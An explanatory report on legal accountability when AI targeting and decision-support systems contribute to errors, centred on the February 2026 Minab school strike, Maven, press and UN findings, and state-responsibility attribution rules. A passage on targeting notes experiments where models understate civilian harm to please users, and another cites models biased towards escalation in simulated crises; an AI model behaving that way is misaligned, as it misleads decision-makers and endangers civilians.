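# Who Answers When AI Advice Contributes to a Military or Diplomatic Error

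## What an AI recommendation is, and the ways to be held to account

Armed forces and foreign ministries use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose targets, estimate threats and draft official texts. In most cases a person still makes the formal decision, such as an officer approving a strike or a minister signing a diplomatic note. If the person follows wrong advice, civilians may die in an attack on the wrong building, a state may use force against a threat that never existed, or a government may wrongly accuse another. Several bodies of law help determine who must answer for such errors, and all of them developed when advisers were human.

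### Software that advises and weapons that act

A decision-support system is software that gives a human decision-maker analysis, rankings or recommendations but does not itself act. It can describe, for instance by filtering and flagging intelligence; forecast, for instance where enemy troops will move; and prescribe, by proposing a course of action or nominating a target (Blanchard and Bruun, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, 2025). Some products do only one of these. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which American forces used in the 2026 war with Iran, is a decision-support system.

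An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines. It differs from a decision-support system in how an error leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system hurts nobody until a person believes the output and acts on it.

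That human step has kept decision-support systems out of much of the regulation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover these systems. They consider the reasoning behind the omission flawed because the software has already narrowed and ranked the options before the human sees them.

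In practice, the categories of decision-support system and autonomous weapon overlap. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages targets by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the classification depends on configuration, orders and command arrangements as much as on the product. They add that a decision-support system effectively becomes an autonomous weapon when its operator passively approves every recommendation.

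### From sensor to strike

American targeting doctrine is a convenient model because it is public and detailed, and NATO's doctrine resembles it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes a cycle of six phases that may overlap: the commander's objectives and guidance, target development, analysis of the available capabilities, the commander's decision, planning and execution of the mission, and an assessment afterwards. In an invented case, a decision-support system recommends a strike on a warehouse at the edge of a town, where an enemy unit stored ammunition last year. The soldiers have since left, and a flour merchant has moved in.

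The commander can make a mistake before anyone has looked at the warehouse. In the opening phase, the commander's guidance covers priorities, the criteria for identifying a target, and any delegation of authority to approve target lists. If the identification criteria are loose, weak cases will get through every later stage.

Next, people and sensors collect data, such as satellite images, intercepted calls, drone video and social media posts. A collector may record the wrong location or pass on an old picture without its date. The enemy may also use decoys or false signals. At the warehouse, a drone films trucks coming and going at night, which could mean the building is an ammunition store or a bakery's supplier.

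The information then enters a target database. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) set out who could then edit the American one. Many users could nominate a new record or request a change, but in the controlled part of the database only accounts with a "responsible producer" code could create, update or delete an entry. The restriction protects quality, but it also meant that an analyst without that code who learned that the soldiers had gone could only request a change, and the old entry would stand until the responsible organisation acted. Where a supporting agency did the work, the joint force still had to ensure the product met its commander's requirements. A stale entry can therefore be the fault of the producer, the joint force that relied on it, or both.

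The system now merges the database with the fresh data. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's scenario, it returns a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to nearby civilians. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options. When the target seems about to move, the analyst asks again, and the system offers the only munition within reach, which has a larger blast radius, with a revised estimate of the harm. Developers can introduce errors at this stage through poor training data or a badly chosen objective. A system might learn to prefer targets that are easy to confirm over more important ones, or to understate expected civilian harm because users respond well to low figures. Researchers have observed failures of these general kinds in experiments with advanced models, but any role they play in real strikes is an inference.

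A system can also mislead without malfunctioning. It is built to filter information, and whoever designed the filter decided what the user would not see. It may also give weight to a meaningless link. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, gives the example of a system that looks for an enemy commander's collaborators and flags someone who merely went to the same school as the commander.

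An analyst checks the output, and intelligence agencies vet the proposed target. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* describes an American manual that requires the electronic folder on a target to contain at least basic entries on collateral damage, and on the intelligence a strike would gain or lose, before vetting can begin. A folder can contain all the required entries and still be wrong. The analyst may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Even a careful analyst learns little by comparing the recommendation with the database entry that produced it.

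A military lawyer then reviews the proposal. In the American system this officer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force, but does not make the decision. *The role of military legal advisers in targeting*, a study of Dutch practice in Afghanistan and in the campaign against Islamic State, also found that the lawyer advises and the commander decides. Legal advice can, however, change which commander decides. Lawfare gives the example of a film scene in which a lawyer tells a commander that a strike likely to kill or injure a girl outside the building needs approval from someone higher up. A lawyer can misread the law, but the more likely failure in the warehouse case is that the lawyer gives sound advice based on a false file, without asking how old the picture was.

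The commander approves, having read the file closely or hardly at all, and may have chosen a heavier weapon than the job needed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish deliberate targeting, which handles planned targets, from dynamic targeting, which handles targets that come up during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours. If the warehouse comes up in dynamic targeting, there is less time for every check described so far.

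Finally, a crew carries out the strike, and may enter the wrong coordinates or fail to report workers arriving for the morning shift. If the assessment afterwards records only that the building is gone, the false entry counts as a confirmed success and may inform the next recommendation.

By this point a commander, a collector, a database producer, a developer, an analyst, a lawyer and a crew have all contributed to the result. Blanchard and Bruun argue that an investigator may struggle to trace an error through this chain because the software can be too opaque for anyone to explain a particular output, and because its behaviour reflects choices that many people made at different times, some of them years before the strike.

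### Warnings and diplomatic texts

Targeting has received most of the attention, but a state can act on bad advice in other areas too. In threat warning, a system analyses radar tracks, satellite images or communications and estimates whether an attack is under way or about to begin. Officials then decide whether to raise the alert or to fire. The system may give a false alarm, or its advice may lean towards force. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research on simulated nuclear crises in which leading language models showed a marked bias towards escalation under time pressure.

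In diplomatic drafting, an official uses a language model to summarise a treaty, translate a statement, or write a note to another government. A few wrong words may misstate a deadline, concede a point that nobody authorised, or present a suspicion as fact. Usually only a few people are involved, perhaps a desk officer and a superior who signs, and no targeting lawyer checks the text before it goes to the other government.

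### Five ways to answer for an error

The same mistake can lead to political accountability, civil liability, military discipline, criminal guilt and state responsibility. Each has its own forum and test, so one may apply even when the others do not.

Ministers, heads of government and sometimes senior commanders are politically accountable to parliaments and voters, and informally to allies. Political accountability requires only that people with the power to remove an official or cut a budget blame that official, not that anyone prove a breach of law. This makes it the most flexible and least predictable of the five forms of accountability.

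Civil liability allows an injured person to sue for money, usually in a domestic court. The defendant may be a government, an official or the company that built the software. The claimant must generally show a duty, a failure to meet it, and harm that the failure caused; some legal systems instead accept proof that a product was defective. International law gives such a claimant little basis for suing an individual. The UN's International Law Commission observed in 2001 that individual responsibility under international law had so far been criminal, but it did not rule out the development of civil responsibility.

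Under military discipline, service members answer to their superiors or to a military tribunal for violating an order, a regulation or a professional duty. An analyst who skipped a required check may have committed such a violation even if the strike was lawful and nobody died. West (2024) argues in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* that units need procedures to report, investigate and punish uses of AI that violate the rules of engagement as well as those that violate the law of war. West also considers commanders professionally responsible for everything their units do, including training.

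Criminal guilt is personal, and the accused answers before a national court or an international one such as the International Criminal Court. The prosecution must prove both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, such as intent or knowledge. Under command responsibility, a superior can also be guilty for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that he or she knew or had reason to know about. A guilty state of mind is hard to prove when everyone in the chain trusted the AI's recommendation. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, report that some commentators have proposed strict liability, which needs no proof of fault. Others speak of a responsibility gap, in which an AI system contributes to harm and no person can fairly be blamed.

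State responsibility is a state's liability under international law for its own wrongful conduct. The state answers to the state it has injured and, for some obligations, to the international community as a whole. It must stop the conduct and make reparation. The rules are in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), or Articles on State Responsibility for short. Lawyers largely accept them as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

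Article 2 requires both attribution and breach. Attribution is the legal step that treats the conduct of a person or body as conduct of the state. A breach occurs when that conduct does not conform to an international obligation that binds the state at the time. An omission can satisfy both requirements. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because Albania knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and did not warn other states.

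State responsibility does not generally require personal guilt. According to the International Law Commission, only the act of the state matters, "independently of any intention", unless the obligation itself contains a mental element. Genocide is an exception because its definition includes an intent to destroy a group. Other obligations set a standard of care, meaning the level of effort a state must make to avoid a breach, and under those the quality of the checks will matter. Even then, the injured state does not have to identify a guilty officer. It also does not generally have to prove damage, unless the obligation requires it.

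A state and an individual can both be responsible for the same unlawful act. A state that convicts the officer who ordered an unlawful strike still owes reparation, and the officer cannot avoid conviction by arguing that the state is responsible. An acquittal, or a decision not to prosecute anyone, therefore does not settle whether the state broke the law.

### The rules a state might break

For attacks during an armed conflict, the obligations themselves come from the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, not from the Articles on State Responsibility. West sets out its three central rules, which Additional Protocol I of 1977 codifies and which are also customary law. Distinction requires an attacker to target only combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively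 to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that a person is a civilian and that a normally civilian object, such as a school, is not in military use. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. West judges compliance with distinction by the information available to the commander or operator when the attack began, so the flour merchant's death does not by itself prove a breach.

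The law on the resort to force, or *jus ad bellum*, governs whether a state may use force at all. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another. The two main exceptions are Security Council authorisation and self-defence against an armed attack. Force in self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. Proportionality here concerns the whole response and its defensive purpose, whereas in the law of war it concerns the civilian harm from a particular attack. The tests are separate, although the Lieber Institute's *Jus ad Bellum and Jus in Bello Targeting* notes that an attack on something other than a military objective can fail both. But a state that believes a mistaken alert and bombs an air base may hit a military objective, harm no civilians, and still have had no right to use force.

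## The strike on the Minab school in February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile hit a working primary school in Minab, a town in the southern province of Hormozgan. The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once been part of that base. American officials have told reporters that old targeting data probably explains the strike. American forces also used AI to plan strikes in the same campaign, so Minab is the main real case for examining who answers when people act on wrong information from software and records. The Pentagon has not published its account of how much AI contributed to this attack, which limits what the case can show.

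### The attack and its victims

The missiles struck between 10.30 and 11.30 a.m., during the school week. UN investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the base, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), a detailed account by a campaigning outlet. They found that two munitions hit the school a short interval apart. The first struck the lower floor. Children then moved upstairs, where the second killed many of them. Just Security counts three missiles for the compound and says that between 170 and 264 pupils were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. AP's (2026) reconstruction, published on 1 July, still treated the number of munitions as unknown.

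There is little doubt that the weapon was a Tomahawk missile. Organisations that specialise in identifying munitions confirmed this, and the investigative group Bellingcat geolocated a video of a missile diving almost vertically into the compound. President Trump at first blamed Iran and later suggested that Iran had its own Tomahawks, but Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, points out that Iran has no known stock of them.

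The number of dead is less certain. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, a figure that KEYT, an American broadcaster, repeated in the summer. Within two weeks of the strike, when the Iranian authorities were reporting at least 175 dead, Human Rights Watch (2026) called for an inquiry into what those responsible knew about the school. It was able to match some names on lists of victims with details on body bags and caskets. The UN investigators concluded that at least 156 people had died, mostly children. *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, gives more than 150 dead, including 123 children. AP found in July that nobody had a complete list. The higher figures come from Iranian officials, and the UN investigators could not enter the country to check them, but all the counts exceed 150.

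### How the school stayed on the target list

The building's change of use was visible from above. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, about ten years before the strike. Google Earth images show an outdoor play area as early as 2017. In 2022, new walls divided a medical clinic from the surrounding buildings. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings, according to Reuters. Anyone who compared a recent image with an old one, or searched the internet, therefore had a fair chance of discovering the mistake.

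On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that an ongoing military investigation had found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data might have led to the strike. According to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, investigators were looking at the Defense Intelligence Agency; Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East; and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies and examines satellite imagery of potential targets. Each handled a different part of the work, so an error by one could easily go unnoticed by the other two.

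At least one American analyst seems to have known that the site was a school and recorded this in a 2019 note, according to The Decoder, which draws on reporting in the Los Angeles Times. The analyst entered the note in a tool that had no link to the target database, so it did not correct the entry that strike planners used. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees both the old database, known as MIDB, and its long-delayed replacement, MARS. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, a spokesperson did not address them directly and said that assigned analysts carry out thorough analysis.

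If this account is right, the failure closely resembles the invented warehouse case, in which correct information existed but never reached the controlled entry. The state's knowledge may also have differed from the commander's, because one part of the American government had recorded that children studied in the building, while the officer who approved the strike seven years later may not have known.

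Planners had further chances to notice the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military leaders who said the base was probably a deliberate target, planned in advance. Central Command has compiled a list of such targets over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Human reviewers normally look over each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for a computer-vision check, in which software compares satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for one at Minab.

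Under that arrangement, the software that could have spotted the new walls and entrances was used only after a person became suspicious, and a reviewer with old pictures had little reason to be. Press accounts also mention warnings to re-verify old intelligence and an optional vetting step, both of which could matter a good deal in assigning blame. The warnings would make the error harder to call unforeseeable if they reached the people who approved the target. Whoever made the vetting step optional may share blame with anyone who skipped it.

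Meanwhile the Pentagon had been cutting the staff whose job was to prevent this kind of accident. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon report, which found that the department's centre for protecting civilians had cut most of its staff. The centre had also scrapped a records database while it developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Human Rights Watch noted that American forces had improved their targeting processes in recent years to reduce civilian harm, so the cuts reversed the direction of policy. Lawfare argued that the military's inquiry should examine whether Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's dismantling of these safeguards had helped make the attack possible.

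The staffing cuts may have contributed to the error, but their occurrence alone doesn't show that they did. The 2019 note and the outdated entry both predate the cuts, and a fully staffed office might also have missed the school. To show that the cuts contributed, an investigator would need to identify a check that the missing staff would have made on this target or similar ones, and that nobody else made in their place.

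### What Maven and its language model did in the campaign

The Pentagon's core targeting software in the war was Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the system at a Palantir conference on 12 March. Maven combined radar data, electronic communications, satellite and drone images, and other intelligence into a single view of enemy positions. It identified the friendly unit best placed to strike a given target, then generated courses of action for that unit, covering details such as the direction of attack and the munitions.

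Officers can plan a strike in Maven by clicking, dragging and dropping within a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Albergotti. The system can also suggest targets and help rank the options for hitting them. It includes Anthropic's Claude, a large language model that scans and summarises relevant documents. Albergotti wrote in March that such models could not yet make targeting decisions themselves, and that neither the military nor Palantir had shown any wish to remove people from the process.

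Summarising is still a consequential job. An expert told Good Morning America that a modern model can almost write the first draft of an intelligence report for a human analyst to review, and can notice, for instance, that none of the people in a photograph were there the day before. The expert was describing models in general, so this is not evidence of what Claude did in Iran. But it suggests that in a case like Minab, a model given fresh images and the 2019 note might have pointed out that they contradicted the database, while a model given only the old entry would probably have produced a clear and confident summary of a naval base.

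The pace of the campaign also mattered. The Decoder reports about 1,000 targets on the first day, or roughly one every minute and a half. Planners had prepared many of the fixed targets long before, so that rate doesn't show how much attention each one received. But the last review before a strike had to cover a very long list in a short time, and reviewers had to find a few bad entries among many good ones.

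### Conflicting accounts of AI's part

Within days, people suspected that AI had contributed to the strike. Reports had already linked Claude to the American capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and the Pentagon and Anthropic were quarrelling in public. In March, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth asking how much the military had used AI in the Iran strikes and whether the Pentagon planned to investigate the school attack as a war crime.

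Albergotti reported the opposite view in the news outlet Semafor on 18 March. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told him that the human intelligence staff who build the target lists and study the satellite photographs were to blame. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base was a fixed site that analysts had listed long before. They also thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since it can take in far more information than a human reviewer.

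This evidence is useful, but much of it concerns normal practice. Albergotti writes that the compound "would have been" a deliberate target and that its place on the old list is "likely", which suggests that the sources knew the system but had not seen the file. They could say with some confidence that no AI was needed to put the base on the list, but they were less able to say what Maven did with the entry just before the war.

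Crootof (2026), a law professor, also blames the Pentagon rather than AI. Her April article, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other killed 10 civilians in 2021 after American forces misidentified them. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, also attributes the Minab strike to what appears to be faulty historical data. By contrast, Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the attack exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The developer's opinion of the technology is informed, but the developer did not witness the American decision. CBS News was the most cautious, saying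 it could not independently verify whether the military had used Claude in the strike.

In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review that the department has not released. According to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the investigators found four contributing causes: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Vedomosti's shorter summary lists the same causes except staffing cuts. Erfan writes a partisan newsletter, and his headline goes further than the finding he reports, since AI was one of several causes. Still, this is the only account from the three months of press argument and the months after it that cites people who worked on the official inquiry as saying AI played a role, and it deserves more weight than outside speculation.

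The reports from March and September conflict less than they seem to, because "AI caused the strike" could mean three things. The first is that Maven picked the school as a target by itself. No public evidence supports that, and Albergotti's account of a decades-old list counts against it. The second is that Maven took an existing entry, ranked it and matched it with a weapon, so that the old error led to a launch sooner. That would fit what Stanley said about the software, but no published record shows it happening for this target. The third is that people checked less because they trusted the system to have checked already. This is what "overreliance" ordinarily means, and it is a human failure. It could have occurred even if an analyst had compiled the faulty list by hand years earlier.

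It is reasonably well established that an American Tomahawk hit the school, that the school was in use, that public information showed what it was, and that the data behind the strike was old. The evidence for the 2019 note and for the finding of overreliance on AI comes from press reports. The facts that matter more for deciding who is to blame are still unknown: what the screen displayed to the person who approved the target, whether that person opened the underlying file, whether Claude summarised it, and whether anybody received and ignored a specific warning about Minab.

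### The UN mission's report

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on the Islamic Republic of Iran published its findings in document A/HRC/63/61 on 17 September. The Human Rights Council had created the mission in 2022 to investigate Iran's crackdown on protesters. Its three members, Sara Hossain, Viviana Krsticevic and Max du Plessis, also examined the war.

The investigators interviewed 73 people and studied satellite imagery, videos, photographs, munitions evidence and 75 documents from the Iranian government. Hossain told the Council on 21 September that they still had no access to Iran and that the findings captured only part of the violations (UN Geneva, *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran*, 2026). The mission also asked the United States for information and a meeting but got no response (Lotz, *UN report*, 2026). Its evidence about the missile and the building is therefore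 much stronger than its evidence about what happened inside the American targeting process. The report also accuses the Iranian government of murder, torture and other crimes against humanity, which makes it hard to dismiss as advocacy for Iran.

The mission concluded that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible" to confirm that the school was a military objective. It also rejected a stray missile as the explanation, finding that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact". Two hits on the same building support the second finding.

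For its second finding, the mission reasoned that American forces meant to hit the building but did not do enough to find out that it had become a school. It described this failure as "beyond mere negligence" and found that the United States had acted recklessly by knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. The mission did not need to find that anyone knew children were inside, although some headlines and summaries make the finding sound like a deliberate massacre of schoolchildren.

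From those findings, the mission drew its gravest conclusion, that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The missile landed where its operators had aimed it, but in the law of war, indiscriminate attacks include those not directed at a specific military objective, as Human Rights Watch explains, so a very accurate strike on a school can qualify. The mission made the same finding about a second strike that day, on a sports hall in Lamerd, where 22 people died. Central Command denies carrying out that attack.

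"Reasonable grounds to believe" is also the threshold at which judges of the International Criminal Court may issue an arrest warrant, but a conviction there requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission cannot bring criminal cases itself. The mission's report is serious evidence of a violation, but the finding is against a state, and a criminal court would have to identify a particular person and prove what that person knew.

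### What the United States has acknowledged

American officials have accepted much more in private than in public. Within about a week of the strike, the military's first reviews pointed to an accidental American attack, according to KEYT. A preliminary assessment then found the United States at fault, according to an unnamed official cited in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). The military opened a formal investigation that was to include interviews with everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. On 10 March, a White House spokesperson said the department would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA.

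The investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official told KEYT that the delay afterwards came from a need to look further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. The 2019 note makes that explanation plausible. It is less convincing given that, as Egypt Independent also reported, by early July the Pentagon had not asked for a review from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the database.

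The closest thing to a public admission came from Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, who told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. On 19 May he said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). A lawmaker complained of "endless stalling". Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose" and that "mistakes are made", which comes close to conceding that the US hit the school but does not accept responsibility for it. AP's reconstruction also quotes him saying "I don't think it was us".

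On 13 July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). When the UN mission published its report two months later, the United States had still not claimed responsibility, and the White House and the Pentagon did not immediately respond to Lotz's request for comment. The Pentagon had still not released its own review on 20 September, when Erfan and Vedomosti relayed Bloomberg's account of it. Erfan, Vedomosti and Lotz do not mention any payment to the victims' families or any punishment of an officer, analyst or official.

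## Whose conduct counts as the state's

American investigators looking into the Minab strike examined three government agencies, and private companies had built much of the software behind the campaign. To decide whether the United States broke the law there, a lawyer must first work out which of these contributions were acts of the United States. A state acts through people, so Articles 4 to 11 of the Articles on State Responsibility set out whose acts and omissions count as the state's. The International Law Commission notes that a state is not responsible for people outside these rules unless it has specially agreed to be.

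Attribution does not show that anyone did wrong, since a lawful strike is just as attributable to a state as an unlawful one. In an investment dispute between a French company and Argentina, the committee reviewing the award criticised the arbitrators for writing of a "strict liability of attribution". According to a United Nations collection of decisions, the committee replied that attribution "has nothing to do with the standard of liability or responsibility".

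This section uses three test cases: an intelligence analyst employed by the government, a contractor's employee who runs a decision-support system inside a military headquarters, and a company that only supplied that system's language model.

### The analyst

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state. The term "organ" includes any person or body with that status under national law, at any level and with any function. The International Law Commission observes that what junior officials do in their official capacity is attributable to the state, even though they may be unable to make final decisions. After the Second World War, claims commissions consistently attributed the acts of mayors and police officers to the state. An analyst's labeling of a building is therefore attributable in the same way as a general's approval of the strike.

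International law also treats the state as a single person, even if its agencies are separate legal bodies under domestic law. The United States could not defend against a claim over Minab by showing that the Defense Intelligence Agency, not Central Command, was at fault for the outdated entry. Writing the 2019 note and failing to pass it on were both American conduct, but whether the state counts as knowing the note's contents depends on the obligation at issue.

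An analyst who breaks the rules still acts for the state. Article 7 attributes an organ's conduct to the state when the organ acts in its official capacity, even if it exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. The Spanish government gave a practical reason for this in 1898, which was that in most cases nobody could prove whether the official had acted on orders. In the leading case, *Caire*, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman, took him to their barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used means that their status gave them.

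Official work counts as the state's conduct even when it is done in a forbidden way, but purely private conduct does not. Suppose standing orders forbid commercial chatbots, but an analyst uses one to translate an intercepted conversation. The chatbot mistranslates a sentence, and a family's house goes on the target list. The error is the state's because the analyst was doing official work. If the same analyst uses the chatbot at home to write a threatening letter to a neighbour, the letter is not the state's conduct.

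The law of war has its own rule for soldiers. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but it has ratified the Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare, which contains the same rule.

### The contractor in the headquarters

The contractor's employee who sets the system's filters and passes ranked targets to an officer wears no uniform, and national law treats the employer as an ordinary private firm. Several states maintain that each state may decide for itself who its agents are, according to Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. But the International Law Commission holds that a state cannot avoid responsibility for a body that in fact acts as one of its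 organs merely by denying it that status.

If the firm is not an organ, Article 5 may still apply. Under that article, the conduct of bodies that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority counts as the state's, but only when they act in that capacity. The Commission's examples include private prison guards with powers of detention and a railway company with police powers. The railway's conduct counts as the state's when it uses those powers, but not when it sells tickets.

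The Commission did not define governmental authority, but it looks at what the powers are, how the state conferred them, what they are for, and how far the body must account to the government for using them. Choosing whom to attack is clearly governmental, whereas keeping the servers running is closer to an ordinary commercial activity such as selling tickets. In many cases the weak point will be the legal basis, because national law must specifically authorise the exercise of public authority, and the Commission calls this a narrow category. A contract for "technical support" may not be enough, even if the employee in practice decides which targets the officer sees. Where Article 5 does apply, nobody has to prove that the military controlled the employee. Article 7 then applies too, so the conduct counts as the state's even if the employee disobeyed instructions.

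The remaining basis for attribution is Article 8, which covers private persons who in fact act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Mačák, in work on cyber operations, reads instruction, direction and control as three separate tests, and the Commission agrees that any one of them is enough. But the instruction, direction or control must relate to the allegedly wrongful conduct. An officer gives such an instruction by telling the employee to run tonight's list without the civilian-harm filter, but not by approving the firm's annual work plan.

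International courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have over a group for the group's acts to count as the state's own. Nicaragua asked the International Court of Justice to hold the United States responsible for all the acts of the contras, rebels whom it financed and supplied. The court refused in 1986. It held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, but ruled that the rebels' violations could be attributed to the United States only if it was proved to have had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. In the *Tadić* case of 1999, the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal accepted a looser test of "overall control", which a state can meet by helping to plan and supervise military operations. The International Law Commission pointed out that the tribunal was deciding individual guilt and which rules of war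 applied, not state responsibility. The International Court of Justice kept its own test in the *Bosnian Genocide* case in 2007.

Zigane argues in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* that the looser test would suit armed groups that use AI with a state's help, because opaque software makes it extremely hard to prove that a state directed a particular violation. The problem is real but narrower than Zigane suggests, because opacity mostly hides why the software chose a target. Investigators can still use messages and witnesses to find out whether foreign officers ran the operation.

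Inside a headquarters, control is usually easier to show because officers assign the employee's tasks and watch the work. Attribution is harder when an employee exceeds instructions. In general, a state that gives lawful instructions to a private person does not take on the risk that the person will carry them out unlawfully. The International Law Commission says a tribunal should ask whether the act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. If the state had effective control at the time, however, the act remains attributable even if the person ignored a particular instruction. An employee who disobeys orders by lowering the confidence threshold to clear a backlog probably still acts for the state, but one who secretly adds a name to the list out of a personal grudge might not. Even then, the officer's acceptance of the list is attributable to the state because the officer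 is a state organ.

### The company that supplied the model

The supplier is the furthest from the state. Private conduct is not generally attributable to a state, and international law treats even state-owned companies as separate from the state. In one case, the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal did not attribute a state-owned oil company's seizure of property to Iran, because there was no proof that Iran had used its ownership to direct the seizure. A customer normally has less power over a company than an owner does. If a developer trains a general model on poor data and sells it to thousands of customers, including a defence ministry, the training is the developer's own conduct.

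The answer changes when the developer works more closely with the state. Bo and colleagues give the example of a private developer who works on a state project to build an autonomous weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective. The developer's conduct would be attributable to the state. Much military software falls between these two cases. When a company adapts its general model to a ministry's specification, the ministry's instructions cover the adaptation but not the years of training before it.

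A state is responsible for its own conduct even when a private company supplies the AI model. Its officials' decision to buy the model and its officers' use of it are both acts of the state. The state also has its own legal duties when it acquires such a system. Whether the supplier is also liable is a separate question, mostly of domestic law.

### Conduct the state adopts afterwards

Under Article 11, a state can take on private conduct after the event, if and to the extent that it acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own. A member of the International Law Commission recalled the seizure of Adolf Eichmann in Argentina in 1960. Argentina had maintained that even if volunteers acted without the Israeli government's knowledge, the government had approved the act afterwards. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly about the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran. The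 militants who stormed it in 1979 were not at first acting for Iran, but the occupation became an act of the state once Iran's leaders endorsed it and decided to continue it.

Article 11 adds nothing in the analyst's case, because the analyst's conduct is already the state's. Likewise, American forces fired the missile at Minab, so the US government's failure to claim responsibility does not affect attribution. Adoption under Article 11 could matter for a contractor who went beyond the mission. If the government then announces the strike as its own success and keeps using the altered list, it may well have adopted what the contractor did. Praise alone is weaker evidence, and a minister does not adopt the way a developer trained a model just by calling the model excellent.

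### When the officer's approval is a formality

In all these cases it was easy to find a person who did something. But an AI system may propose targets so quickly, and from so much data, that the officer who approves them cannot properly judge them. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, complains that scholars have given state responsibility only cursory treatment, and cites the work of Berenice Boutin, another international lawyer, as a rare exception. Both conclude that a state can be held responsible for what its forces do with present-day AI, but they disagree about the legal reasoning that supports this conclusion.

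Boutin starts from the premise that only human conduct can be attributed to a state. This is correct under current law, and Pacholska accepts it. The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a draft of its commentary, states that every act of a state must involve some human action or omission.

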